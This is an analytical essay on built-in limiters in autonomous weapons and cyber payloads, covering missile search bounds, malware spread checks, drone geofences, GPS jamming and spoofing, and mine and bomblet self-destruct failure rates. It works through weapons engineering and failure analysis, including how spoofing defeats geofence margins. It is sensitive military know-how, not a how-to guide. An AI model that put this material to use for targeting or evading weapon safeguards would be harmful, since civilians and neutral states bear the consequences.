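# Built-in scope limiters for autonomous weapons and cyber payloads

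## What a built-in limiter does and the two ways it fails

A scope limiter is a function built into a weapon or program that halts it outside set bounds of place, time, target or number. Examples include land mines that go inert when a battery runs down, drones that turn back at a stored boundary, and computer worms that stop spreading on a certain date. Limiters matter most where nobody can recall the weapon. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention, and a self-copying program may reach machines its author doesn't know about. In both cases, the operator's intent is represented only by a few stored values and a routine that checks them.

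Brimstone, an anti-armour missile that entered Royal Air Force (RAF) service in March 2005, carries a typical set of such values. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by a squadron weapons leader, lists what the crew enters before launch: the target's position, the distances at which the missile starts searching, stops searching and destroys itself, and a mode of attack. After that, the original version needs nothing more from the aircraft. It flies out, scans the ground ahead with radar and compares the returns with stored descriptions of armoured vehicles. The trade site Army Technology explains that starting the search late lets the missile pass safely over friendly troops, and the comparison lets it ignore houses and cars. If no vehicle matches, the missile flies on to its self-destruct point. The Washington think tank CSIS calls the searched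 area a "kill box".

According to Mulholland, crews fired 22 Brimstone missiles in the RAF's 2005 service trials and scored 21 hits. That is a strong record, but it is weak evidence about the missile's limiter because the crews were firing at targets they wanted to hit. Testing the limiter would require firing Brimstones into search areas that contain only buses and farm machinery and counting the hits.

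### Place, time, target and number

A weapon's scope is the set of conditions under which its operator has accepted that it may act. Brimstone's start and stop distances limit where it may act. They also roughly limit when, since a missile that cannot hover covers a given distance in a predictable time. A weapon that can circle over an area and wait needs a separate time limit. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), which summarises a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that people set the loitering time, area and target category for such loitering weapons in advance.

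A bound on the target can describe a kind of thing (any tank) or one particular thing (that tank). Britton, Manchanda and Salmond, of the British defence research company QinetiQ, expected rules of engagement to push missile seekers from the looser standard to the stricter one. Their paper *Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors* proposed sending the missile a map of all the objects around the target, so that the seeker could pick out the right vehicle partly by its neighbours.

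A limit on number sets how many engagements the operator has allowed. A Brimstone crew chooses how many missiles to release, and in an attack on a column each missile hits the nth vehicle it meets, where n depends on the order of release. RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* quotes Justin Bronk, an air power researcher, as saying that the missiles "communicate between each other" to avoid attacking the same target. Mulholland describes a simpler method, in which the release order divides the targets, and lists a data link among future improvements. In software, the limit is usually on how many machines a program may infect, or how often it may copy itself from one of them.

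Operators don't have to set all four bounds. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that his drones had killed Russian soldiers in a 2024 trial with no link to any operator. AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that there were ten drones and that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. If the account is right, place was in effect the only limit chosen to restrain the drones, though their batteries and explosives would also run out.

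### Sense, compare, act

Every limiter works in three steps. It senses a condition, such as position, elapsed time, the shape of a radar return or the language setting of a computer. It compares the reading with a stored bound. Then it acts on the result, for example by halting the weapon, turning it back, destroying it or leaving it inert. Britton and colleagues describe the comparison in missile seekers, where every algorithm for acquiring targets compares the attributes the seeker measures with values that somebody defined before the weapon's use.

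A limiter can fail because its reading is wrong. An enemy can drown out a radio signal that the weapon relies on (jamming) or replace it with a false one (spoofing). Readings can also be wrong without enemy interference. Britton and colleagues worry about clutter on the ground, which produces false detections, and about flights so long that the target has moved by the time the missile arrives. Software has similar problems. Many networks translate the addresses of their machines, so an address does not reliably show whose computer a program has reached, as Raymond, Conti and colleagues (2013), from West Point, US Cyber Command and a security company, point out in *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage*, a survey of malicious software.

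The comparison can also fail when the reading is correct, because the stored bound is mistaken, out of date or too coarse. Brimstone had this problem within a few years. Its designers expected massed enemy armour, a scenario that FlightGlobal calls far removed from the counter-insurgency campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq. In those campaigns, according to Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, a school bus full of children had much the same microwave signature as a pickup truck full of insurgents. A check that admits only tanks would reject both vehicles. Once the enemy drives pickups, the operator has to either widen the stored description, which would also admit the bus, or stop using the self-guiding missile for that job.

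The RAF largely gave up Brimstone's fire-and-forget mode. New rules of engagement required a person to watch each engagement until impact. Think Defence, a British defence site, traces the solution to an urgent requirement of 2007 for a laser seeker that lets a person point out the target. The seeker was in service by December 2008. *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025), from the missile's manufacturer, MBDA, still lists fire-and-forget as one of three modes.

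A limiter's action fails when its check gives the right result but the step that should follow doesn't happen. A self-destruct charge may fail to fire, or a deletion routine may contain a bug. Raymond and colleagues report that both the Morris worm of 1988 and Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, had limits on their spread that did not work.

### Passive, active and hybrid controls

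Some of the three steps can happen outside the weapon. Raymond and colleagues call a control passive when the program observes its surroundings and acts only on its internal logic. They call it active when an outside decision-maker issues commands or sends new code. A hybrid control combines the two. For example, the program might inspect a machine's configuration and, depending on what it finds, contact its controller for instructions.

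The division between passive and active controls applies to missiles as well as malware. A fire-and-forget Brimstone has only passive controls, while the laser seeker adds an active one. Passive controls keep working when the link to the operator fails, but they can use only what people knew before launch. Active controls allow new human judgement after launch, but they stop working if the link fails. A hybrid also needs a rule for what to do when it requests operator input and gets no reply, and that rule determines which way it fails.

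The survey covers 18 programs, from Elk Cloner (1982), which spread on Apple II floppy disks, to Flame (2012), whose controllers could send a module that wiped it from a machine. The most basic control is a check for an existing copy. The Stoned virus had one in 1987, because a second infection would have overwritten the disk's original boot record. Later programs also checked the operating system, the date, the installed software and the attached hardware. Melissa (1999) mailed itself to only 50 entries in a victim's address book, Code Red (2001) left alone any machine that held a file named "notworm", and the first version of Conficker (2008) skipped computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout.

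Raymond and colleagues use these cases to build a framework of the levels at which a developer can place a check. The bottom of the framework covers physical access to the target and the hardware attached to it, down to serial numbers. The middle covers network protocols, software and settings, then signs of who uses the machine, such as account names and certificates. The top covers the people who can start, stop or redirect the whole operation. Raymond and colleagues conclude that developers can craft cyber weapons carefully enough to affect only specific systems and organisations, but warn that control is "only as good as the intelligence informing its development".

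The survey supports the warning better than the optimism. Its 18 cases show that programmers have written many kinds of conditions into their code, but the paper doesn't report how often the conditions held, and quite a few had nothing to do with restraint. Some programs quit when they detect a debugger, which hinders analysts and protects only the programmers. The Michelangelo virus checked the date so that it could delete data on 6 March.

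The security company ESET was much more pessimistic. It concluded from its own work against malicious code that the effects of releasing such code are hard to predict and that there is "tremendous scope" for losing control of it. Distinguishing a program's spread from its payload, the part that does the damage, resolves part of the disagreement. A precise check can keep the payload dormant on the wrong machines while copies of the program spread almost anywhere, and Raymond and colleagues list unintended infection and unintended execution as different harms. But the owners of those machines still have to find and remove the program.

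### False stops and false continues

A limiter can fail by halting a weapon that is within its scope (a false stop) or by letting a weapon act outside its scope (a false continue). The probability of a false stop when the weapon is in scope is *a*, and the probability of a false continue when it is out of scope is *b*. Within a single check, demanding a closer match to the stored description lowers *b* but raises *a*. The seeker that Britton and colleagues propose attaches a confidence measure to its choice of target, so a commander could adjust the threshold to suit the rules of engagement.

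Designers can also stack several checks and let the weapon act only if every one of them passes. If the checks err independently, then for *n* of them:

- probability of a false continue = b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ
- probability of a false stop = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

Take three checks, each with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.1. A false continue now requires all three to err, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. A weapon that is in scope gets through only if all three work, which has probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.857, so it stops wrongly about 14% of the time. Compared with a single check, false continues have fallen a hundredfold and false stops have nearly tripled. Other ways of combining the same three checks give other bargains:

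| Rule for letting the weapon act | False stop | False continue |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 5% | 10% |
| All three must pass | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| At least two of three must pass | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| At least one of three must pass | 0.01% | 27.1% |

The two-out-of-three rule beats a single check on both counts, though it lets through 28 times as many false continues as the strict rule.

The multiplication is valid only if each check can catch the breach in question, and checks on place, time and target mostly cannot substitute for one another. If a missile strays across a border at the permitted hour and finds a real tank there, it correctly passes its time and target checks, and only the place check can stop it. The probability of a false continue is then 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.09, rather than 0.001. Reaching 0.001 would take three separate ways of establishing where the missile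 is.

Even those could share a cause of failure, which is the usual reason the assumption of independence is wrong. Brimstone's start-search, stop-search and self-destruct distances all depend on how far the missile has flown, and Army Technology describes navigation by an inertial system, which works out position from the missile's own movements. If all three distances rest on that estimate, drift in one instrument shifts them all. Similarly, a program may run five checks on the machine it has reached, all based on one faulty reconnaissance report. Suppose that in one out-of-scope case in a hundred a common fault defeats every check at once. Adding more checks then cannot bring the probability of a false continue below 0.01, which is ten times the figure for three independent checks, but each one still adds false stops.

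### Three tests outside the firing range

These calculations treat errors as accidents that happen at stable rates. Once a limiter is fielded, people change those rates, and the limiter must withstand three kinds of pressure.

An enemy will interfere with the limiter. Anyone who knew about Code Red's "notworm" file could create one to cause a false stop, which in that case benefited the public. False position signals can make a weapon stop when it should continue or continue when it should stop. An intelligent opponent also has every reason to look for a fault that defeats all the checks together, so the assumption that the checks fail independently is least plausible when someone is working against the limiter.

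Other people may reuse the weapon. A limiter restricts only the copies that still contain it, and someone who captures a program can change the limiter's conditions or take out the payload and build a new program around it. Raymond and colleagues concede that their framework is of little use to malicious actors who write code without regard for ethics. The framework also doesn't address control of a program by anyone other than those who released it.

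The operator also wants a weapon that works. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 launches go out of scope, with the error rates used above. A single check produces about 48 false stops and 5 false continues. Three strict and independent checks produce about 135 false stops and almost no false continues, so the operator loses nearly 90 more good shots to prevent five bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the five would have hit, but the lost shots are what a commander sees every week. Developers of cyber weapons have another reason to keep their checks coarse, whatever the law of war requires. Raymond and colleagues note that a very fine-grained check can give investigators clues to who built the weapon, and that a victim who finds it early enough can identify the intended target and strengthen the defences there.

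## Geofences on drones and guided weapons

The usual limit on where a drone may go is a geofence, a stored boundary that the vehicle compares with its estimated position. When the vehicle reaches the boundary, it takes a set action. A stay-in fence surrounds the permitted area, while a stay-out fence surrounds a forbidden one, such as an airport or a neutral country. In *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, slides from NASA's Langley Research Center, Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues describe a "conceptually simple" system with four steps: load the limits, navigate within them, identify impending violations and act to avoid them. They class a breach as potentially catastrophic, citing an unmanned aircraft that flew away from Fort Huachuca in Arizona and reached Bergen Peak in Colorado, roughly 1,000 km away.

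### From the stored line to the turn

The boundary is a list of corner points, often with a minimum and maximum altitude. People draw it before the flight, so it depends on their maps and on what they know about who is where.

Estimating the vehicle's position is harder, and a drone may combine several methods. A satellite receiver works out its position to within a few metres by timing signals from several satellites. The error does not grow during the flight, but the signals are so faint when they arrive that they are easy to jam. An inertial system like Brimstone's, which tracks the vehicle's own movements, has no incoming signal to jam, but its small errors accumulate. A good aircraft unit drifts by about a nautical mile an hour, or 0.5 metres per second, and the cheap sensors in an expendable drone drift much faster. Terrain matching compares the height or appearance of the ground below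 with a stored map. Each match removes the accumulated drift, but the method needs distinctive ground and is of little use over open water.

In one common method, the software checks whether the vehicle is inside the boundary by drawing a line from its position to a distant point and counting how many times the line crosses the boundary. An odd count means the vehicle is inside. The software then calculates the distance to the nearest edge and triggers the action when that distance gets too small.

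The action a geofence triggers depends on the vehicle. A drone can turn back, circle, land or cut its motors. A missile in its final dive has no time to divert, so it can only destroy itself or leave its warhead unarmed.

### How wide the margin has to be

A drone that starts to turn at the line will cross it before the turn is complete. The fence therefore has to trigger early, at a distance *m* from the line:

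m = kσ + vτ + R

Here σ is the standard error of the position estimate, *k* is the number of standard errors the designer chooses to cover, *v* is the speed, τ is the reaction time and *R* is the turning radius. The first term allows for the drone being closer to the line than estimated. The second is the distance it travels before it starts to turn. The third assumes that the drone approaches the line head-on, in which case it moves *R* metres closer while turning parallel to the line. A drone approaching at a slant needs less room.

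Suppose a drone flies at 50 m/s, reacts in 2 seconds and turns with a radius of 250 m, which requires banking at about 45 degrees at that speed. Its satellite fix has an error of 10 m. With *k* = 3, the margin is 30 + 100 + 250 = 380 m. An enemy then jams the satellite signal, and the drone falls back on inertial sensors whose error grows by a metre every second. After 300 seconds the error is 310 m and the margin is 930 + 100 + 250 = 1,280 m.

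| Time since jamming began | Position error | Margin with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m | 380 m |
| 1 minute | 70 m | 560 m |
| 5 minutes | 310 m | 1,280 m |
| 1 hour | 3,610 m | 11,180 m |

If the errors follow a bell curve, a drone flying straight at the line has about a 1 in 740 chance of crossing it when *k* = 3. Choosing *k* = 2 would cut the five-minute margin to 970 m but raise the chance to about 1 in 44.

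The margin also has to grow with the position error. If the designer fixes it at 380 m, the reaction and the turn take 350 m, leaving only 30 m for position error. After five minutes of jamming, when the standard error is 310 m, the drone would cross the line in about 46% of head-on approaches.

A wide margin reduces the area where the drone can operate. In a permitted square with sides of 5 km, a 380 m margin leaves 72% of the area open to the drone. A 1,280 m margin leaves only 24%, and the drone will turn away from any target in the rest of the square. These are false stops, and an enemy can cause them with just a jammer.

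### When the enemy chooses the error

A drone can detect jamming because the signal disappears. Its computer can then start a clock and widen the margin with each second. Under spoofing, the receiver still reports a clean fix with its usual error of 10 m, so the formula still gives a margin of 380 m, but the enemy chooses the true error. The enemy can defeat a 1 km margin by shifting the apparent position by 2 km, and a 10 km margin by shifting it by 11 km. Raising *k* doesn't help, because σ describes only the instrument's accidental error.

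A second instrument that the enemy can't interfere with helps. Suppose the drone's computer rejects any satellite fix that differs from the inertial estimate by more than *k* inertial standard errors. The inertial estimate will nearly always be within *k* standard errors of the truth, so an accepted fix can be wrong by at most 2*k* standard errors. With an inertial standard error of 310 m and *k* = 3, that is 1,860 m, which brings the whole margin to 2,210 m. The margin is finite again, but it now depends entirely on the quality of the inertial unit. The calculation also requires the two instruments to be independent. Many navigation systems use satellite fixes to correct their inertial units, so false fixes can corrupt both.

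In June 2012, a team from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated GPS spoofing at White Sands, New Mexico, by sending false civilian signals to a small hovering helicopter drone. The drone dropped towards the ground until a safety pilot took over.

Iran claims to have spoofed a US military drone six months earlier, which would have been much harder. In December 2011 it displayed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy reconnaissance drone that had been flying from Afghanistan. An Iranian engineer, speaking anonymously, told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's communications and then supplied false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. US officials blamed a malfunction. It is unclear why a malfunctioning drone would have come down in such good condition, or how spoofers would have got past the encrypted signals that military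 receivers can use and whatever inertial navigation the drone carried. Neither government has published flight data that would settle the matter, so the case is poor evidence for either view of military geofences. The White Sands test is better evidence, but it applies only to civilian receivers.

### Geofences that end the flight

The best engineering work on making geofences reliable comes from civil aviation and space launch. Dill, Young and Hayhurst's *SAFEGUARD* describes a NASA Langley system that monitors and enforces limits set before a drone takes off, including where it may fly, how fast and how high. Safeguard operates independently of the autopilot, partly because commercial autopilots are complicated and expensive to certify, whereas a separate unit that only enforces the limits can be simple enough to check thoroughly. An operator could then use an autopilot that hasn't been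 certified, as long as the geofence unit has been.

In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues wanted to enforce the rules for small civil drones, such as keeping below 400 feet and at least five miles from a commercial airport. In a test that NASA describes, Safeguard shut the drone down in flight. The drone fell into a net the team had set up and was damaged but possibly repairable.

Cutting the motors changes the last term of the margin. The drone no longer needs room to turn, but it keeps moving forward as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 400 feet takes about 5 seconds, so a drone flying at 50 m/s would land some 250 m further on. That happens to equal the turning radius in the example.

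The NASA test shows that a separate unit can override an autopilot, and a bug in the autopilot cannot disable that unit. A jammer could still defeat both if they relied on the same satellites for their position. NASA was also designing for civil airspace, where the main dangers are wind, faults and careless pilots.

One successful shutdown is weak evidence about a system's failure rate. US launch rules require a rocket's flight safety system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence where the danger to the public is high. To show this by trials alone, an operator would need 2,995 successes without a failure, the smallest *n* for which 0.999ⁿ is no more than 0.05. Destroying that many rockets is impractical, so engineers support the reliability claim with duplicated parts, analysis and component tests.

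On some rockets, an on-board computer compares the flight path with stored limits and issues the destruct command without waiting for anyone on the ground. Such a system issued the command on the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, on 20 April 2023, after the rocket left its expected trajectory. The vehicle broke up after an "unexpected delay", according to a letter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) quoted by MyRGV. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the delay lasted nearly a minute (Fortune, 2023).

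When the FAA (2023) closed the investigation that September, it listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system. In its letter, the agency told SpaceX to show that it had made the relevant fixes before getting permission for another launch. SpaceX said it had improved the system's reliability, according to SpaceNews.

The computer had sensed the deviation and compared it correctly with the limits. The failure was in the action, which broke up the vehicle too late. In the drone example, a delay of 50 seconds instead of 2 would raise the five-minute margin from 1,280 m to 3,680 m. A reliability figure for the destruct command therefore needs to include a deadline.

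### Stray drones on NATO territory

The field evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. In July 2025, two Russian Gerbera drones crossed into Lithuania from Belarus. Searchers found the second at a military training ground about 100 km inside the country, carrying about two kilograms of explosives. In August, fragments of a Ukrainian drone were found near Elva in Estonia. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) lists these cases as precursors to a worse week in March 2026, when Ukraine was attacking the Russian oil ports of Primorsk and Ust-Luga.

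A Ukrainian drone came down in Lithuania on the Monday night of that week after flying over Belarus. At about 2:30 a.m. on 25 March, another drone detonated in the Krāslava region of Latvia, and at 3:43 a.m. a third hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. Nobody was hurt. The head of Estonia's Internal Security Service confirmed that the drone at Auvere was Ukrainian. Egils Leščinskis, deputy chief of Latvia's joint staff, said the one in Latvia had "most likely veered off course or was affected by electromagnetic warfare measures".

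On 29 March a Ukrainian drone crashed in Finland, and police said it was carrying an unexploded warhead, according to Ta Nea's *Συναγερμός σε Εσθονία και Λετονία* (2026). In May a drone crashed near an oil storage site in Rēzekne, Latvia, and the dispute over the government's handling of it led to the prime minister's resignation, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). On 19 May a Romanian fighter on a NATO mission shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia. The Estonian military said that Russia had been using heavy electronic warfare at the time, "including GPS spoofing and jamming", according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026). Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at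 least four drones entered Baltic airspace on the night before 11 November.

Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, said that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered the country's airspace on 12 days in 2026, and that six had crashed there. ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) quotes him comparing this with the "thousands" of drones sent at targets near Estonia, and reports that most of the 39 stayed for only minutes. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 2% of the drones strayed into Estonia. The true number of incursions could be higher, because Estonian radars detect drones below 100 metres only intermittently.

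That percentage can't be read as the failure rate of a geofence without knowing whether the drones had one. If they stored Estonia's border as a stay-out line, it failed at least 39 times. Otherwise, the figures show how often long-range drones stray without a geofence.

Officials also disagree about the cause. Heorhii Tykhyi, spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry, said that Russia redirects the drones on purpose. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, agreed that Russia "is guiding these drones to NATO territory", in European Pravda's *Estonian foreign minister* (2026). Moscow has accused Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover, according to Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat*. Herem listed errors in the drones' settings, technical faults and Russian air defence, both electronic and physical, as possible causes. He said that nobody could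 give a substantiated explanation for a drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia into Estonia on 11 November. But he saw no grounds to doubt that the drones' entry was unintentional on Ukraine's part.

Herem's position fits the evidence best. Steering a drone into a chosen country requires successful spoofing, while jamming around the ports would scatter drones in many directions. Checking whether stray drones went disproportionately towards the Baltic states would help distinguish the two, but the public counts include only drones that reached a NATO country and omit those that strayed within Russia.

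A geofence would have trouble here even against plain jamming. Military Times reports that some targets lay up to 1,000 km from Ukrainian territory. The drone in the example would need about five and a half hours to fly that far. With its satellite signal jammed throughout and no terrain matching, its error would reach 20 km, for which the formula gives a margin of 60 km. Auvere, in Estonia, is less than 50 km from the port of Ust-Luga, so a fence around Estonia with that margin would put the port off limits. An operator who wants to hit the port has to accept a thinner margin or pay for better navigation.

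Hanno Pevkur, who was Estonia's defence minister in May, said the easiest remedy was for Ukrainians to control their drones better (Euromaidan Press, *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones*, 2026). Inbox.eu, drawing on Estonian reporting, quotes him as adding that the drones have "so-called kill switches" and that Ukraine can destroy one remotely if it is seen to leave its course. Remote destruction would require a working radio link and someone who knows where the drone is, and both are doubtful under the jamming that Estonia's military described.

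At sea, a different limiter, a timed self-destruct, did activate. Ukraine lost control of four naval drones to suspected Russian electronic warfare on 4 June 2026, and one exploded the next day in the Romanian port of Constanța, according to Popescu (2026), in *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones*. WPXI's *A Ukrainian maritime drone explodes at a Romanian Black Sea port* reports that the other three also self-destructed, two offshore and one just outside the port. Romania's defence minister said that Ukraine had told Romania when the drone would self-destruct, which gave the authorities time to clear the port, according to HuffPost Greece's *Υπουργός Αμυνας Ρουμανίας*. Nobody was hurt. The drone exploded inside a neutral country's harbour because its self-destruct was set by time, regardless of location. The warning that protected people there depended on the two governments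 being on good terms.

### Limits that a supplier can change

A drone's manufacturer, as well as an enemy, can alter its geofence from outside. DJI, the Chinese company that leads the world market in small drones, introduced a geofencing system in 2013 that stopped its drones from entering restricted zones around airports and other sensitive sites. On 13 January 2025 the company began replacing its US zones with official FAA data, and the former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", as DJI (2025) announced. Pilots now get a warning and decide whether to fly on. DJI had made similar changes in the European Union in 2024, and Heise's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* reported that more EU countries would follow.

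Some observers suspected that DJI replaced its geofences with advisories to retaliate against the US government. *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), reports that DJI denied this and cited a longstanding plan. The technical change was small. The drones still estimate their position and the app still compares it with a map, but the app now only shows a message at the boundary. A software update was enough to make this change on drones that people already owned.

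Suppliers can tighten limits as well as loosen them, as SpaceX has done with Starlink, its satellite internet service. Both sides in Ukraine have put Starlink terminals on drones, and SpaceX can control where and how the terminals work because every connection runs through its network. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage as far as Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, later saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In February 2023 SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones. For a Ukrainian commander, both restrictions were false stops imposed by someone outside the chain of command.

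In early 2026, Russia was using attack drones that carried Starlink terminals. At Ukraine's request, SpaceX introduced a speed limit that cut off terminals moving faster than about 75 km/h, according to Ukrainian reports. This was a crude limit because it could separate a fixed-wing drone from a terminal in a dugout, but not a Russian drone from a Ukrainian one. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, apologised to the Ukrainian users it affected. In February, Ukraine and SpaceX added a register of approved terminals, and unregistered ones inside Ukraine stopped working. Because the register identifies each terminal, it can be used to distinguish the two sides, unless Russian troops capture an approved terminal and use it before anyone removes it from the list.

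## Self-destruct and self-deactivation in mines and submunitions

Land mines and submunitions, the small bombs that a shell or a larger bomb scatters over an area, provide much better evidence of failure rates than the drones that strayed over the Baltic states, which don't show how often geofences fail. Armies have used mines and submunitions by the thousands and millions, and the ones that fail stay on the ground until clearance teams find, identify and count them.

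A mine is a crude autonomous weapon that selects its target with a sensor, such as a pressure plate or a magnetic detector. Most submunitions explode when they hit the ground, without selecting a target, but some carry a self-destruct device that investigators have studied closely.

The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine contact mines was the first treaty to require such a limiter. It banned unanchored mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes once they had missed. The convention set no maximum failure rate, and states whose mines couldn't meet the rules promised only to convert them as soon as possible.

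### Timer, charge and battery

The modern equivalent on land is the scatterable mine, which aircraft, guns or dispensers scatter over the ground. *Military Operations* (2002), a study of mines in the 1991 Gulf War by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, quotes a 1998 US Army field manual on how the mine's timer works. The mine needs two signals at launch. One is usually physical, such as spin or acceleration, and the other is electronic and also starts the self-destruct clock. After a delay that lets the mine come to rest, it tests its own circuits. About 0.5% of mines fail this test and self-destruct immediately.

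The remaining mines stay active until something sets them off or their set time runs out, usually after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, when they self-destruct. They do this at between 80% and 100% of the set time, so four-hour mines start exploding after 3 hours and 12 minutes. An early explosion is a false stop, and it shortens the minefield's life. A mine that is still live after its set time is a false continue.

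Self-deactivation is the back-up if self-destruction fails. The fuze needs battery power to fire, so the mine stops working when the battery runs out, which should happen within 120 days in US mines. Self-deactivation doesn't depend on a part moving or a charge firing at the right moment, but it leaves the explosive in place, and a clearance team can't tell from the outside whether the battery is flat.

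Each part can fail. If the electronic signal never arrives, the clock doesn't start. A faulty detonator can leave the mine intact when the time is up. A battery that runs out early prevents the self-destruct but also disables the mine, while one that lasts too long leaves a live mine behind. Former employees of a clearance contractor told GAO that they thought they had seen mines explode in Kuwait, with no apparent trigger, more than a year after the war, and that they suspected the desert heat. If they were right, self-deactivation had at most stopped those mines from responding to victims, and the explosive could still go off.

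### One in ten, then one in a thousand

The main international standard is in the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol took effect on 3 December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' treaty record.

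The Technical Annex to Amended Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers anti-personnel mines delivered by artillery or aircraft, and those laid by hand outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days. For remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires such features only "to the extent feasible".

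The annex doesn't give a separate failure rate for the back-up. If the two features fail independently, and *q* is the share of batteries that outlast the 120 days, then:

0.10 × q ≤ 0.001, so q ≤ 0.01

Of 10,000 mines that just meet the standard, 1,000 have not self-destructed by day 30 and 10 are still live at day 120, so a self-deactivation back-up that fails 1 time in 100 is enough.

Now suppose that 0.5% of the mines share a defect that defeats both features, such as a circuit fault that stops the clock and also reduces the drain on the battery. That defect alone leaves 50 live mines.

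| 10,000 activated mines | Not destroyed at day 30 | Live at day 120 |
|---|---|---|
| The two features fail independently | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.5% share a defect | 1,045 | 60 |
| 0.5% share a defect, and every other battery runs down on time | 1,045 | 50 |

At day 30 the defect raises the number of live mines only from 1,000 to 1,045, a difference a tester could easily attribute to chance. By day 120 there are six times as many live mines as the protocol permits. Better batteries would hardly help, because the back-up could not have worked in most of the remaining mines. To meet the standard, the manufacturer has to keep shared defects below 1 in 1,000 even if everything else works perfectly.

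The Pentagon told GAO that every US self-destructing mine since 1970 had used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design, so a mistake in that design could affect several types of mine at once.

The 1-in-1,000 limit is also much harder to check than the 10% limit. To show by trials alone, with 95% confidence, that no more than 10% of mines fail to self-destruct, a tester needs 29 successes in a row. The 1-in-1,000 limit requires 2,995, the same number as for a rocket's flight safety system, and the tester has to wait 120 days. The protocol has no inspectorate to run either test.

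### The M85 in Norway and Lebanon

The M85 is a 292-gram Israeli bomblet, and a typical 155 mm artillery shell carries 49 of them. Israel Military Industries developed it because older American bomblets had high failure rates, and by 2007 it was widely regarded as the best self-destructing type available. States were then negotiating a treaty on cluster munitions, the weapons that carry submunitions, and some wanted to exempt bomblets with a self-destruct device or a failure rate below 1%.

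*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study led by the charity Norwegian People's Aid, examined how the M85 bomblet performed when Israel fired it into South Lebanon in 2006. Colin King is a former British Army bomb disposal officer and Ove Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, so the study wasn't purely the work of campaigners.

The bomblet arms as it falls. A ribbon on its tail unscrews the firing pin, and spin from the shell pushes a slide into position. The slide's movement also lights a slow-burning fuse. If the bomblet doesn't explode on impact, this fuse should set it off 15 seconds after lighting, normally 5 to 7 seconds after it lands.

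The back-up is only partly independent of the main fuze, because both need the slide to travel all the way and use the same detonator. King and colleagues count at least 20 things that can go wrong before either one is ready to work.

Investigators could establish a failure rate at three sites in Lebanon by finding the empty shells and counting the duds, the bomblets that had failed to explode. Norway tested its own stock of the M85 under controlled conditions that same year.

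| Where | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian trials, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.1% |
| First site near Aytarun | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| Second site near Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Site in Sur district | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together, the three Lebanese sites had 42 duds from at most 392 bomblets, or about 11%. A failure rate of 1% would have produced about four.

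The sample is only eight shells, and it is biased because a shell that left no duds would never have appeared on a clearance team's list. But this bias is too small to explain the result. At a true rate of 1%, about 61% of shells would leave no duds, and the rest would average 1.3 duds each, so the apparent rate would be 2.6%. Another clearance organisation estimated 1.5 to 3% at a different site, but it had made only a brief visit and expected a full search to find more.

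The study understates the problem in one respect. King and colleagues excluded shells that opened too low or hit the ground unopened, because little can be learned about the bomblet from those failures. Including them at the Sur site raises the failure rate from 12% to 25%. People living nearby face the same danger from either kind of dud. In April 2007 a woman in the village of Aynata died when she disturbed a buried M85 in her garden.

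The Norwegian trials show that a low overall failure rate can be poor evidence of how well the limiter works. The impact fuze failed to explode 130 of the 9,408 bomblets. Of these, 95 had not armed, so the self-destruct device could work only on the other 35. It destroyed 26 of those, or 74%. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%. Even a perfect device would have left the 95 unarmed bomblets, just over 1% of the total.

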